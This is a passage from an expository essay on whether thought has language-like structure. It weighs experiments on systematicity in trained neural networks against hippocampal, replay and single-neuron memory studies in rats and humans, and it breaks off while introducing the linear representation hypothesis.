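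Larger languages make a list less practical, but a network can still take shortcuts. A good score is stronger evidence when the test differs more from the training. Vegner and colleagues use Robert Hadley's 1994 scale. A learner is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words that it has already seen in the same positions. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions where it has never seen them, including inside embedded clauses. SCAN's random split probably requires only weak systematicity, so the 99.8% on that test is little evidence about structure.

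Failure can also be misleading, because a network may represent the parts of a problem correctly but score lower because of the notation, as apparently happened with COGS, or fail to use what it represents. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a transformer's activity contained the hidden variables behind a task, but the network did not use them when it was given new combinations.

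Khandelwal and Pavlick found two routes to correct answers in one model, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters. The answers alone would not have shown which route the model took, but the researchers also translated its activity at each layer into the words it was closest to producing. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it had to go from a film to the director's birth year, the director's name never appeared, even when the year was right. The model was only slightly more likely to have high accuracy on tasks where the intermediate step was easier to detect.

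### Swapping a role inside a network

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch and then looked for structure by intervening in them. Each problem consisted of a complete pattern of three items and the first two items of another pattern, which the network had to finish in the same way. Li and Webb used arbitrary tokens, but with words the two kinds of problem would look like this:

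- ABA: cup, sky, cup; pen, dog, … → pen
- ABB: cup, sky, sky; pen, dog, … → dog

The network has to register whether the third item repeats the first (role A) or the second (role B). Li and Webb averaged the network's activity at the third item over 1,000 ABA problems, and again over 1,000 ABB problems built from the same tokens. Subtracting one average from the other cancels out the tokens and leaves a vector for the difference between the two roles. They added this vector, at every layer, to the activity at the third item of a new ABA problem, without changing the items themselves. They counted a flip if the network now answered "dog" instead of "pen". For ABB problems they did the reverse.

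A high flip rate means that the network represents a role in much the same way whatever item fills it, and that its answer depends on that role. This is a simple form of role-filler independence. The rate depended heavily on how varied the training was.

| What varied | Least varied training | Most varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training problems | 200: near 0% flips | 100,000 or more: 100% |
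| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The first row is the least surprising. Networks trained on very few problems memorised them and failed on new ones, so they had no general rule that an intervention could reverse.

The last row is more informative, because every network there scored near the ceiling on familiar kinds of problem. If some tokens always play A and the others always play B, a network can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. Performance on familiar problems could not distinguish this shortcut from the general solution. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, the networks that had relied on the shortcut failed. Swapping the role vector also had almost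 no effect on these networks.

That result holds for a vocabulary of 100 tokens. The top of its range, 98%, is puzzling because the 5% in the third row also comes from networks with 100 tokens and two rules. The networks that reached 98% were trained on more problems, which may explain the difference. Timing may also matter, because the flip rate in networks with small vocabularies can jump long after they become accurate.

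With larger vocabularies, training alone enabled networks to handle reversed roles, even when each token had appeared in only one role in the training data. This resembles understanding "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject, which Hadley's strong systematicity requires, although these tests did not include embedded clauses. The networks in the early studies did this poorly.

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols. One version did not share certain weights between positions in the sequence. Another used a single set of weights for three operations that normally have separate weights in the step that selects which earlier items to use. Both still reached a 100% flip rate, and a version that compared items differently reached about 90%. So they tried a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers with no mechanism for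 relating one position to another. It needed about twice as many training steps but reached 100% in all five runs.

Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data matters and the architecture does not, but their results suggest a weaker conclusion. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the standard network had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, while a much smaller transformer had a rate of 96%. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut. If so, size is an architectural feature that can make structure more likely, even though none of the special features they removed was necessary.

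Variety also mattered in a second task, where a network read "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". Still, a role with two possible values is much simpler than a language of thought. The networks also reproduced only part of what researchers have found in large language models. They developed the "symbol abstraction heads" that turn an item into a marker of its role, but not the rest.

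### Whether training concedes the point

A defender of the classical view can reply that such networks get their structure from symbol users. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and programmers wrote the rules behind SCAN and the ABA problems. On this view, a network that becomes systematic has copied existing structure, and we still need to explain the minds that produced that structure.

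This is a good reason not to treat language models as an account of how human thought first became systematic. Fodor also attributed a language of thought to infants and animals, which cannot have acquired it by reading. But the reply confuses structure in the data with structure in the learner. The ABA problems follow a rule, as does much of nature, yet the multilayer perceptron had no symbols or roles before training. If it then learns to represent roles independently of their fillers, this supports the thesis that systematic thought needs structured representations, but counts against the further claim that the architecture has to supply them.

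The other classical reply is that even a successful training method doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas say a theory must explain why there are no "punctate" minds, which could think one of two such related thoughts but not the other. They accept Aizawa's point that a symbolic grammar can block one of the two, but answer that this takes an extra restriction, which makes the grammar more complex.

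That is a reasonable answer, but a similar one also works for networks. With thousands of tokens, learning each one's usual role may be more complicated than learning to compare positions, so a network under pressure to find a compact solution will tend to learn the general method. Both explanations then rely on simplicity. Classical theorists still have an advantage, because they can derive the result from the grammar, while connectionists have to establish it by experiment for each kind of network and data.

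Critics of the networks disagree about how much to demand of them. Woydt and colleagues say that a method that reliably made networks compositional would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism, but Goodale and Mascarenhas would still ask why the method worked. Chalmers requires that normal development reliably produce the structure. That seems the right standard for a theory of actual minds, since brains also need suitable experience to develop. Li and Webb's experiments meet this standard for one small task by identifying a condition under which structure reliably appears.

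The two accounts make different predictions about a learner that has met only a few items, each always in the same role. When the roles change, the learner should fail if structure comes from varied training and succeed if the architecture supplies it. Kim and Linzen cite evidence that children as young as 20 months can use a noun in a role in which they have not heard it. But children of that age have already heard a lot of varied speech, and Li and Webb's networks with large vocabularies did something similar. A decisive test could not use children, because the experimenter would need to control the learner's whole experience.

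## The hippocampus as evidence for structured thought

Li and Webb could control everything their networks learned and then edit the networks' internals. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain, but for more than 50 years they have recorded single neurons in and around the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe. People with damage to it have trouble remembering events, finding their way and imagining scenes. All of these involve familiar things in particular arrangements, such as a friend at the table and a door behind her, so the hippocampus is a natural place to look for binding.

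### Cells that map the surroundings

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found neurons in the rat hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers later found other types of spatial cell, many of them in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input.

| Type of cell | When it fires |
|---|---|
| Place cell | The animal is in one small area |
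| Grid cell | The animal is at any of many points that form a triangular pattern across the floor |
| Head-direction cell | The animal's head points in a particular direction, such as south |
| Border cell | The animal is right beside a wall or other edge |
| Object cell | The animal is near an object |
| Object-vector cell | The animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object |

Together these cells seem to provide the kind of mental map that Tolman proposed. Their firing doesn't depend on any one sight or smell. Even in the dark, where the rat has to work out its location from its own movements, a place cell can fire when the rat reaches the usual spot.

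When a rat enters a different enclosure, a place cell that used to fire in the northeast corner may fire in the centre, or not at all. This change, called remapping, allows a limited number of cells to cover many environments. Border cells are more consistent, and two that fire along opposite walls in one enclosure will also fire along opposite walls in the next.

### A border cell as a predicate

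In *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available*, Kazanina and Poeppel (2023) argue that these cells provide the main things a language of thought needs. They propose that a border cell implements the predicate BOUNDARY(X), where X is the location the cell covers. If there is a boundary at X, the cell fires, which amounts to "true".

The predicate seems to be abstract. One border cell fired along the west wall of an enclosure and, after experimenters removed the walls, along the edge of a 60-centimetre drop. Another fired at a newly added wall but stopped when they lifted it out of the rat's way, so the cell was apparently responding to an obstruction, whatever it looked like. Border cells also fire immediately at boundaries new to the rat. Object cells similarly keep firing if experimenters swap one object for another, and stop if they remove the object.

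Because these cells respond in the same way to any boundary or object, Kazanina and Poeppel infer that other neurons represent which object it is. They interpret this separation as role-filler independence.

A language of thought must also combine its predicates. Some cells fire only when the rat is at a border and facing a particular way, but Kazanina and Poeppel accept that fixed combinations like this can't produce new thoughts. Their main evidence is a type of cell, discovered by Cacucci and colleagues, that responds to a location together with a direction. Such a cell might fire in the northeast corner only when the rat faces south. In a new enclosure, it would still fire only when the rat faces south, but now in the centre. Kazanina and Poeppel conclude that the brain computes the combination afresh in each environment. They suggest that a similar cell could combine "book" with "purple"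 on one occasion and with "orange" on another.

They acknowledge that this covers only predicates with one argument, joined by "and". They don't know how neurons would represent "not", "or", "if", quantifiers such as "all", or a predicate with two arguments such as LOVES(x, y). They also don't claim that all thought is spatial or takes place in the hippocampus, and they mention, for example, human neurons that respond to one particular person.

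The comparison between border cells and predicates is looser than they suggest. A smoke alarm responds to kinds of smoke it has never been exposed to, but that gives us no reason to credit it with the predicate SMOKE(X). A predicate has to combine with different arguments, but many border cells respond mainly to a boundary on one side, such as the west or the south. This looks more like a conjunctive code for "boundary to the west" than a symbol for "boundary" that the brain can attach to any location. The rat evidence is also only weak support for claims about how people think of purple books. The rat's cell changes its combination when the rat changes enclosures, whereas a person can think of a purple book and then an orange one without leaving the room.

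### Van Bree's objections

Van Bree (2024), in *Why the neural ingredients for a language of thought are not like spatial cells*, argues from remapping, a change in how spatial cells respond when the environment changes. Some kinds of remapping are compatible with treating these cells as symbols. If a cell fires less strongly, or the area it covers bends to follow a curved wall, it still represents the same thing. If a place cell starts responding to a new location, one could say that the same predicate has a new filler. But some cells stop responding to any location in a new environment. A language of thought needs symbols that are available in every context, so van Bree concludes that these cells cannot be such symbols.

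This only slightly weakens the comparison between border cells and predicates, because border cells mostly keep their function from one enclosure to the next. It weakens the argument about combination more, because the cells that combine location with direction remap in much the same way as place cells. The requirement is also too strict if it applies to single cells, since a computer program can keep the same variable at a different memory address each time it runs.

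Defenders could therefore say that the symbol belongs to a whole population of cells. Van Bree replies that populations change too, as cells gain, lose or switch spatial roles. Some unknown mechanism must allocate these roles, and van Bree thinks the real ingredients of a language of thought would be found there. The mechanism might depend on synapses, with grid cells as a scaffold, or on molecular memory of the kind Gallistel favours. The computer example supports van Bree, since a program that moves its variables around must keep track of their addresses. Kazanina and Poeppel claimed that the mechanisms of spatial navigation are sufficient to represent the symbols and operations of a language of thought. They haven't shown this, because they don't explain how the roles are allocated, though the cells could still be part of the system.

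Van Bree next objects that the spatial cells have no syntax. "Border to the west, object to the south" describes the same surroundings in either order, but "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" mean different things. This overstates the importance of order, since in logic "P and Q" is also equivalent to "Q and P". What matters is which item goes with which role, and the cells do record that, because a border to the south and an object to the west would activate different ones. They can therefore solve a problem like that of the red apple and the green pear. But they lack a relation with two roles, which Kazanina and Poeppel had already listed as missing. This is a serious gap, since Fodor's standard example of systematicity is a relation of this kind. And since the parts of a map can also change places, the evidence so far doesn't favour sentences over maps.

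The most difficult objection concerns the fillers. In BOUNDARY(X), the filler is a location, and van Bree asks where the brain represents the location itself and how it inserts that location into the predicate. Kazanina and Poeppel use "filler" for a location in their formula, but for the identity of the object in their argument for role-filler independence. Separate neurons for identity would not show that the brain represents location separately from "boundary". Grid cells are an obvious candidate for encoding location, but they don't explain how the brain binds a location to the predicate.

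### A map of states and transitions

Many computational models of the hippocampus treat it as a map of the states an animal can be in and the transitions between them, without using predicates. A state need not be a place. If a rat has to turn left and right on alternate trips through a maze, being in the central corridor before a left turn is a different state from being there before a right turn, and some hippocampal cells fire in only one of these states. Neuroscientists call such a map a state space, but it differs from Churchland's, whose axes are the activities of units.

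In the simplest models, states have no internal parts, and the animal learns from experience which states follow which. These models explain many recordings, but a rat that learned only this way would have to learn each new room from scratch. Even moving one wall could force it to relearn a large part of the map.

*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the brain builds these maps from reusable parts. One part represents where the animal is, and others represent the distance and direction to each wall, object or reward, as object-vector cells do. Each part changes by its own rule as the animal moves. If food is one step east and the rat steps north, the food is now to the southeast, and this is true in any room. The rat can therefore work out the transitions in a new room without learning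 them.

The hippocampus binds these parts together at each location. Bakermans and colleagues assume it does this with Smolensky's tensor product, so five grid cells and four reward-vector cells would need 20 hippocampal cells, one for each pair. Each fires only where both its inputs are active, so it would look like a place cell in a recording. This also explains why some hippocampal cells fire at a fixed distance and direction from certain objects but not others.

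In the model, the connections between hippocampal cells store each combination. When the rat returns to a location, the grid code for that location retrieves the code for where the reward is. This gives a possible answer to van Bree's question about fillers, because location has its own code and multiplication binds it to the rest of the combination. Conjunctive cells in the hippocampus are therefore not evidence against structured thought, since the reusable parts may be in the cortex that sends input to the hippocampus.

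### What the simulations and recordings found

Bakermans and colleagues tested whether such maps would be useful by training networks to choose the best direction to travel to reach a reward. Some networks received only their absolute location, while others received the distances and directions to the reward and the walls. Both kinds did well in the environment where they trained, even with several walls, but only the second kind did well when the walls and reward moved.

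That result was almost inevitable, because the first kind of network had no information about where the walls and reward had moved. The result shows that the proposed parts are enough to guide behaviour in a new arrangement, but not that brains use them. The simulations also replaced the hippocampus with a simple lookup table, so they did not test whether neurons could do the binding.

An animal that finds food has to record the food's direction from everywhere else in the room, and walking to every spot would be slow. Bakermans and colleagues think the brain records these directions through replay, in which hippocampal cells fire in rapid sequence while the animal rests or pauses, as if it were moving along a path. In their simulations, one imagined visit to each location was enough, whatever path the replay followed. A standard method that passes reward estimates from each location to its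 neighbours needed many more visits when the path was random.

The theory predicts that some cells will fire for a location during replay before they fire when the animal is there. Bakermans and colleagues published this prediction in a preprint before testing it on existing recordings from rats. The rats had to alternate between a fixed "home" well and other wells that changed at random. For each spike during replay, the researchers used the activity of the other neurons to infer which location the replay represented. They then checked whether the cell fired more at that location after the replay than before.

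On average it did after replays at the home well, and the increase remained when the researchers considered only locations more than 50 centimetres from home. There was no such increase after replays elsewhere, including in a sample matched for time. When the home well moved the next day, some cells seemed to gain a field at the same distance and direction from the new well and lose the corresponding one near the old well. This is what we would expect if the brain were reusing a code for "home is that way". However, the researchers couldn't follow individual cells from one day to the next, so they inferred these shifts from how each cell's activity changed during the second day.

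They found something similar in a maze with four rooms, where some doors were locked halfway through the experiment. Cells that fired outside their usual fields while the animal was at a locked door were more likely to develop new fields. They treat this result as only suggestive because they could not detect replay directly in those recordings.

These findings fit the theory well, but they don't show that replay caused the new fields, because something else may have produced both the replay spike and the later change. Bakermans and colleagues also predict that grid cells and object-vector cells replay the same path together, one relative to the room and the other relative to the object. Nobody has tested this directly, and earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether grid cells and hippocampal cells replay in step.

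### Replay as a way of combining ideas

In *Replay and compositional computation*, Kurth-Nelson, Behrens and colleagues (2022) go further and propose that a replay can string together any set of items, each tagged with its role, and derive new knowledge from the combination. Someone who knows that a laptop contains a processor, and that the processor draws 30 watts, might in this way infer that the laptop draws at least 30 watts. Because the items are active one after another, they don't blend together as they can when a network adds several tensor products in the same units.

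Replay does more than repeat past experience. Rats that had only run up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turned left or right replayed paths straight across the top. Other rats replayed paths into a part of a maze they could see but had never entered.

There is also some evidence for role tags. Liu and colleagues taught people a rule for sorting scrambled objects into two sequences of four. They recorded the participants' brains with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They trained one set of decoders to recognise each object and another to recognise its position or sequence, whatever the object was. The position decoders also worked on objects left out of their training. While the participants rested, the objects replayed in the order given by the rule, not the order in which people had seen them. Signals for each object's position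 and sequence appeared about 50 milliseconds before the signal for the object. The signals for position and sequence had also replayed before the participants saw the objects, which suggests that the roles existed independently of their fillers.

Sun and colleagues found a simpler separation in mice that had to run four laps of a track for a reward. Some hippocampal cells fired at a particular place on a particular lap. On a new track, each of these cells fired at a different place but on the same lap as before.

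In *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* (2023), Schwartenbeck and colleagues trained 20 people to work out how to build silhouettes from blocks. Each silhouette needed three of four possible blocks, and one particular block was always needed. As people considered a new silhouette, their MEG signals first showed sequences that paired this constant block with each of the others, including the one that didn't belong. Soon afterwards, the signals showed sequences linking the other two blocks in the solution. Since the blocks had no order in time, these sequences are hard to interpret as memories or predictions of events, and look more like attempts at a solution.

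Kurth-Nelson and colleagues call their hypothesis speculative, and the evidence is far from showing general-purpose thought. "Third item in the second sequence" is a much simpler role than "subject" or "verb". The MEG recordings of role tags could not show where in the brain the tags were. The sequences might also be a by-product of reasoning that happens elsewhere. To rule this out, experimenters would have to disrupt replay and see whether people or animals could still draw new conclusions. Disrupting replay in rats impairs spatial learning, but that isn't a test of reasoning. Even the link to planning is uncertain. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes one experiment in which replay predicted where rats would go next and another in which it was unrelated to their next choice.

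### Who did what to whom in the cortex

Bakermans and colleagues point out that people with hippocampal damage can still combine words into sentences. If there is a language of thought, it can't depend on the hippocampus alone.

Frankland and Greene (2015), in *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, looked in that part of the brain for representations of who did what to whom. They scanned students with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen, as the students read sentences such as "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog". According to the Harvard Gazette's *How the brain builds new thoughts* (2015), one region carried information about who performed the action, and an adjacent region carried information about whom it was done to. The pattern for "dog" as the actor was recognisable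 even with a new verb. The two regions therefore resembled a pair of registers, one for each role.

Their follow-up, *Two Ways to Build a Thought* (Frankland and Greene 2020), complicates this. They scanned 48 people reading 240 sentences made from six animals and eight verbs, and tested which kinds of role best predicted brain activity for held-out sentences. In the temporal region, the best predictor was a broad role that applied across verbs, such as the moose as the one acting, although the evidence was weaker than in the earlier study. Separate areas again seemed to represent the two roles, but this time the difference between the areas was not significant.

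A region at the front of the brain instead encoded narrower roles, such as the moose as the one who surprises. This code is conjunctive but partly reusable, since it was the same whether the moose surprised a hawk or a cow. In part of the hippocampus, sentences that shared such a combination produced *less* similar patterns than other sentences did, though the effect was only marginally significant. This difference would help keep memories of similar events apart, and it fits the idea that the hippocampus stores whole combinations while the cortex supplies the parts.

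Liang, Glitz and colleagues, in *Distinct roles of hippocampus and neocortex in symbolic compositional generalization*, found a different pattern. When people had to combine a shape and a colour to infer a location, the hippocampus seemed to represent the separate features, and several areas of cortex seemed to represent the combinations. The tasks may explain the difference, since reading about a moose is quite different from using a rule to find a location. Each point in an fMRI scan also averages the activity of many thousands of neurons, so the hippocampus could contain some cells for parts and others for combinations that could not be distinguished in either study.

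## How human neurons bind the parts of a memory

Electrodes can distinguish neurons whose activity a scanner averages. Surgeons sometimes implant them in people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and fine wires at the tips pick up the firing of single neurons. Doctors choose the sites for medical reasons, so researchers record from whichever neurons are near the wires.

If you met Ana at a café, your hippocampus might store the meeting as one conjunctive pattern, using neurons that fire only for that meeting. Or it might link neurons for Ana to neurons for the café, and reuse both in other memories.

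### Pointers and separate patterns

Indexing theory, which Teyler and DiScenna proposed in the 1980s, favours the first answer. The sights, sounds and smells of the meeting produce activity in many parts of the cortex. Hippocampal neurons that are active at the same time become linked to this cortical pattern and serve as an index, which can reactivate the pattern but does not store its content. If the smell of coffee later revives part of the pattern, that part activates the index, and the index activates the rest.

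Most of the evidence comes from animals. *Engram neurons* describes experiments in which suppressing the hippocampal neurons active during learning kept the corresponding cortical neurons from reactivating. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* discusses chickadees, food-hiding birds whose hippocampal activity resembles a barcode when they form a memory.

The rival theory starts from concept cells. One such cell might fire for different photographs of Jennifer Aniston and also for her written or spoken name. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) argues that these cells are the building blocks of memories for events, and that groups of them come to overlap when their concepts occur together. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried, 2015), patients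 learned to associate a person with a place, and within a few trials many neurons that had responded to one also fired for the other. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think concept cells are pointers too, but to details about Ana rather than to everything that happened at the café.

Conjunctive codes would help keep similar memories apart. Suppose each element of a memory activates 100 neurons of its own. Then coffee with Ana at the café and coffee with Ben at the café each activate 300 neurons, and they share 200. If each memory instead activates a random 300 of 100,000 hippocampal neurons, the two will share about one on average (300 × 300 / 100,000 = 0.9). Producing distinct patterns from similar inputs is called pattern separation.

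Rodents show clear signs of pattern separation, which means storing similar experiences as distinct patterns of neural activity, but Quian Quiroga argued in 2020 that the human hippocampus doesn't do this. *Plasticity of hippocampal memories in humans* describes fMRI evidence that it does. Part of the hippocampus responds less when the same picture appears again, but its response recovers if the second picture is only similar, such as one of a different apple.

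### Neurons for whole episodes

Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, looked for index neurons in 30 patients. In the first of two experiments, 16 patients saw an animal with two pictures of famous faces or places and imagined a vivid story connecting all three. After a block of about 20 stories and a short distraction, they saw each animal again and tried to remember what went with it. They learned and recalled each story only once, and got about 68% right.

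For each story, the researchers compared a neuron's firing with its average, once during learning and once during recall, and multiplied the two values. They called a neuron episode-specific if it fired unusually strongly both times for a remembered story and the product was higher than 99% of those they got by shuffling the stories. Of 585 hippocampal neurons, 136 met both criteria, 117 of them for only one story.

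A neuron that responds to giraffes could also pass, because the animal appeared both times. Kolibius and colleagues therefore excluded neurons that responded within a second of the animal appearing. This would miss a neuron that responds to one of the famous faces, which might fire again when the patient remembered the face. The second experiment, with 14 patients, controlled for this better. Each story had only two pictures, and afterwards the patients saw every picture six more times, so the researchers could discount responses to the pictures. Even so, 38 of 216 neurons passed, significantly more than chance.

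The proportions overstate how common such neurons are. Each neuron could pass the test on any of the stories, and the researchers did not correct the results for single neurons to account for these multiple chances. In the nearby parahippocampal cortex, 15 of 104 neurons passed, no more than expected by chance. Many of the 136 are therefore probably false positives, although the total was too high to be explained by chance alone.

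The link to memory is also uncertain. Forgotten stories had few episode-specific neurons, but patients forgot fewer stories than they remembered, and the difference between forgotten and remembered stories was not significant once the researchers allowed for this. Because no picture belonged to more than one story, the researchers also could not test whether a neuron would stop firing if one element changed. If a patient imagined a boat in only one story, a neuron for boats might fire during both learning and recall and look like a neuron for the whole episode.

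### The same person in two stories

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, put the same element in different episodes. For each patient, they chose two people or places to which the patient's neurons already responded and wrote two stories about each. In one story, the patient visits the Iguazu Falls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who admires the patient's colourful shirt. In another, the patient meets Chan in different circumstances. Nine patients learned and retold their four stories 10 to 15 times.

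The researchers recorded 737 units, each a single neuron or a few that they couldn't tell apart, in the hippocampus and the amygdala next to it. During learning, 33 units responded more to one of the two chosen people or places than to the other. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories, and during recall none of the 22 they could test did. None of the other 704 units distinguished the stories during learning. A decoder using all the units identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where chance was 50% for each.

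Rey and colleagues suggest that the brain distinguishes two meetings with Chan by activating the neurons for Chan together with neurons for one place or the other. This is plausible, but their recordings don't show it. If the wires had picked up active place neurons along with the neurons for Chan, the decoder should have been able to distinguish the stories.

### Separate neurons for pictures and questions

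In the largest of these three studies, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026), Bausch, Niediek and colleagues recorded 3,109 neurons in the hippocampus and nearby areas of 16 patients. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". Two pictures followed, one after the other, and the patient chose the one that better answered the question. Four pictures and five questions made 20 combinations, and each came up about 30 times.

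The researchers found 597 stimulus neurons, whose firing depended on the picture. One fired for a biscuit whatever the question was. They also found 200 context neurons, whose firing depended on the question, including one that fired for every picture after the question "Older?". Only 73 neurons were in both groups. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness, but chance would have produced about three.

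Both codes carried over to new combinations. Using neurons pooled from many sessions, a decoder trained to identify the question during some pictures was right 76% of the time during others, compared with 20% by chance. A decoder for pictures was right more than 99% of the time across questions.

The question was no longer on the screen when the pictures appeared, so the brain had to combine the two. While patients looked at the pictures, activity in the hippocampus partly returned to the pattern that the question had produced. When stimulus neurons in the entorhinal cortex fired, context neurons in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This link was absent before the experiment, appeared during it and remained afterwards, as if the task had strengthened connections between the two groups. It was stronger when the patient had just read the question that the context neuron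 responded to most.

The evidence for this link is thin. It comes from 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and the effect was significant in three of six sessions. The stronger connections could not record which question went with which picture on a given trial, because every picture appeared with every question. Bausch and colleagues suggest that a question leaves its own context neurons easier to excite, so that the next picture mainly activates those, which would bind the picture to the question for a few seconds. They propose testing whether connections can store a lasting pairing by showing each picture with only some of the questions and checking whether only the corresponding neurons become linked.

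### How far the results conflict

Kolibius and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to stand for combinations, Bausch and colleagues found few, and Rey and colleagues found almost none. Part of the difference comes from how they chose the pictures. Rey's and Bausch's teams used pictures to which some neuron already responded, which favours neurons for single items. So the ratio of 597 to 50 is weak evidence of how common each type is. The 200 context neurons are a fairer comparison, because the researchers did not choose the questions based on neurons' responses. Even then, a preference for one combination in 20 is harder to detect than a preference for one question in five.

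The number of episodes tested also affects how many indexing neurons a study can find. Suppose that 10% of hippocampal neurons each index one of 40 episodes. Then only 1% would index one of four stories, or about seven of the 704 units in Rey's study that did not respond to a particular person or place. The study's test may also have been too strict to detect these, since about seven units should have passed its threshold by chance, but none did.

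Indexing theory is about single experiences, but by the tenth retelling a patient may know a story more as a fact than as an event. Rey and colleagues doubt that one learning trial and one recall trial are enough to show that a neuron responds reliably. They also looked at firing around the moment the person appeared or the patient said the name, while Kolibius and colleagues averaged over much longer periods. A neuron that fires only once all the parts of the story have been combined might therefore appear in one analysis but not the other.

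The studies don't contradict each other outright, and the hippocampus may well contain both kinds of neuron. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* reports a sparse signal for particular remembered words that was found only in the hippocampus. In *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus*, Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,506 neurons in 97 patients, who sometimes mistook new pictures for similar ones they had seen. Even when patients made this mistake, some neurons responded differently to the new pictures than to familiar ones. This is good evidence for pattern separation in humans, but telling two similar pictures apart doesn't require a neuron for a particular person in a particular place.

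### From a pairing to a relation

An index neuron for a whole episode has no role-filler independence, because no part of it stands for the giraffe or the face. The cortical patterns it points to could still have that independence. An index might also serve as the label that Smolensky considered giving each sentence so that facts stored in the same units don't get mixed up.

Rey's results suggest that the brain represents a filler in the same way across episodes. However, the person in these stories was always someone the patient met, and so had much the same role throughout. The stories therefore did not test what happens when the role changes. Bausch's results come closer to showing that the brain represents roles and fillers independently, because the responses of most picture neurons did not depend on the question, and those of most question neurons did not depend on the picture.

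But a question like "Bigger?" applies equally to both pictures, unlike a role such as subject or object. Activity in neurons for the train, the biscuit and size doesn't record which of the two is bigger. Similarly, neurons for Ana, Ben and pushing could all fire whether Ana pushed Ben or Ben pushed Ana. Two unrelated index neurons could distinguish these events but, like other conjunctive codes, would not explain systematicity.

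The brain might mark roles by the order in which neurons fire. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, examined firing order in 17 patients who learned a story linking 6 to 12 pictures. By the sixth retelling, patients recalled nearly 99% of the items correctly. That night, concept cells for items in the story fired together during deep sleep, but not in the story's order. The patients still knew the order the next morning, so something else must have preserved it. In the MEG study by Liu and colleagues, the brain replayed objects in a meaningful order, but those participants were awake, and MEG cannot pick out single neurons.

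### Sentences and files about the past

The psychologists Mahr and Schacter (2023), in *A language of episodic thought?*, look for sentence-like structure at a different level. They analyse a memory as

remember[past, specific, factual, self (EPISODE)]

where EPISODE is the remembered scene and the other terms say how to take it. Replacing "remember" with "imagine" gives a different thought about the same scene. People can move a remembered basketball game into the future, or come to disbelieve a memory while still picturing it. In one study, people who could recall the content of an event they had imagined were often unsure whether they had imagined it in the past or the future. Mahr and Schacter see this as evidence of role-filler independence.

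It is evidence that the brain stores a scene separately from its status. But separate storage doesn't show that the memory is language-like, because a photograph with "2019, real" written on the back also has a separate label and is still a picture. Mahr and Schacter have better evidence for a language in people's ability to remember imagining something, which puts one of these structures inside another. They also suggest that the scene itself may have language-like parts, but say that researchers have barely explored this. EPISODE is still a single slot in the formula, so it doesn't show how the brain records who pushed whom.

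The philosopher Andonovski, in *Engrams as Mental Files*, compares a memory trace to a mental file, which in philosophy is a representation that refers to one thing and collects information about it. Andonovski proposes that the file is the whole trace, which consists of a hippocampal index that keeps it distinct from other files and a cortical representation of what the event was like. The file is about a particular birthday party because that party caused it, not because its contents describe the party correctly. This explains how someone can remember the right party and be wrong about the cake.

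Memories share connections, so it is hard to see how each could be a separate file. Andonovski replies that traces can overlap and still work as distinct units, as long as each keeps its own index. But the cortical pattern changes from one recall to the next, so the index probably has to change with it. Andonovski then has to say that a continuous causal history makes it the same file, which is much harder to check than whether the same neurons fire. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, points out that neuroscientists have not settled whether a trace consists of molecules, synapses or something larger.

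Another objection is that files may not be needed at all. *Mental Filing Systems* discusses Goodman and Gray's argument that a person can treat several pieces of information as about the same thing without a file that contains them. Andonovski also admits that files are supposed to be parts of thoughts, whereas a memory trace may be only machinery that makes thoughts possible. If the proposal withstands these objections, it gives a language of thought something like a name for each remembered event. The entries in the file could still be pictures, maps or sentences.

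## Reading a network as a space of features

Electrodes in a patient's brain record only a small number of neurons, but researchers can record every unit in an artificial network on as many inputs as they like. They then have thousands of numbers to interpret for each word. The most common approach is close to Churchland's state spaces, except that researchers look for meaningful directions in the space instead of regions.

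### Fitting many features into few units

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes each concept as a direction in its state space and adds together the directions of whichever concepts are present. Researchers call these concepts features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the activity vector f is a weighted sum,

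f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

where aᵢ is the direction for feature i and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The second is that a simple probe can read each feature back, so that some vector bᵢ has a dot product with f close to zᵢ.

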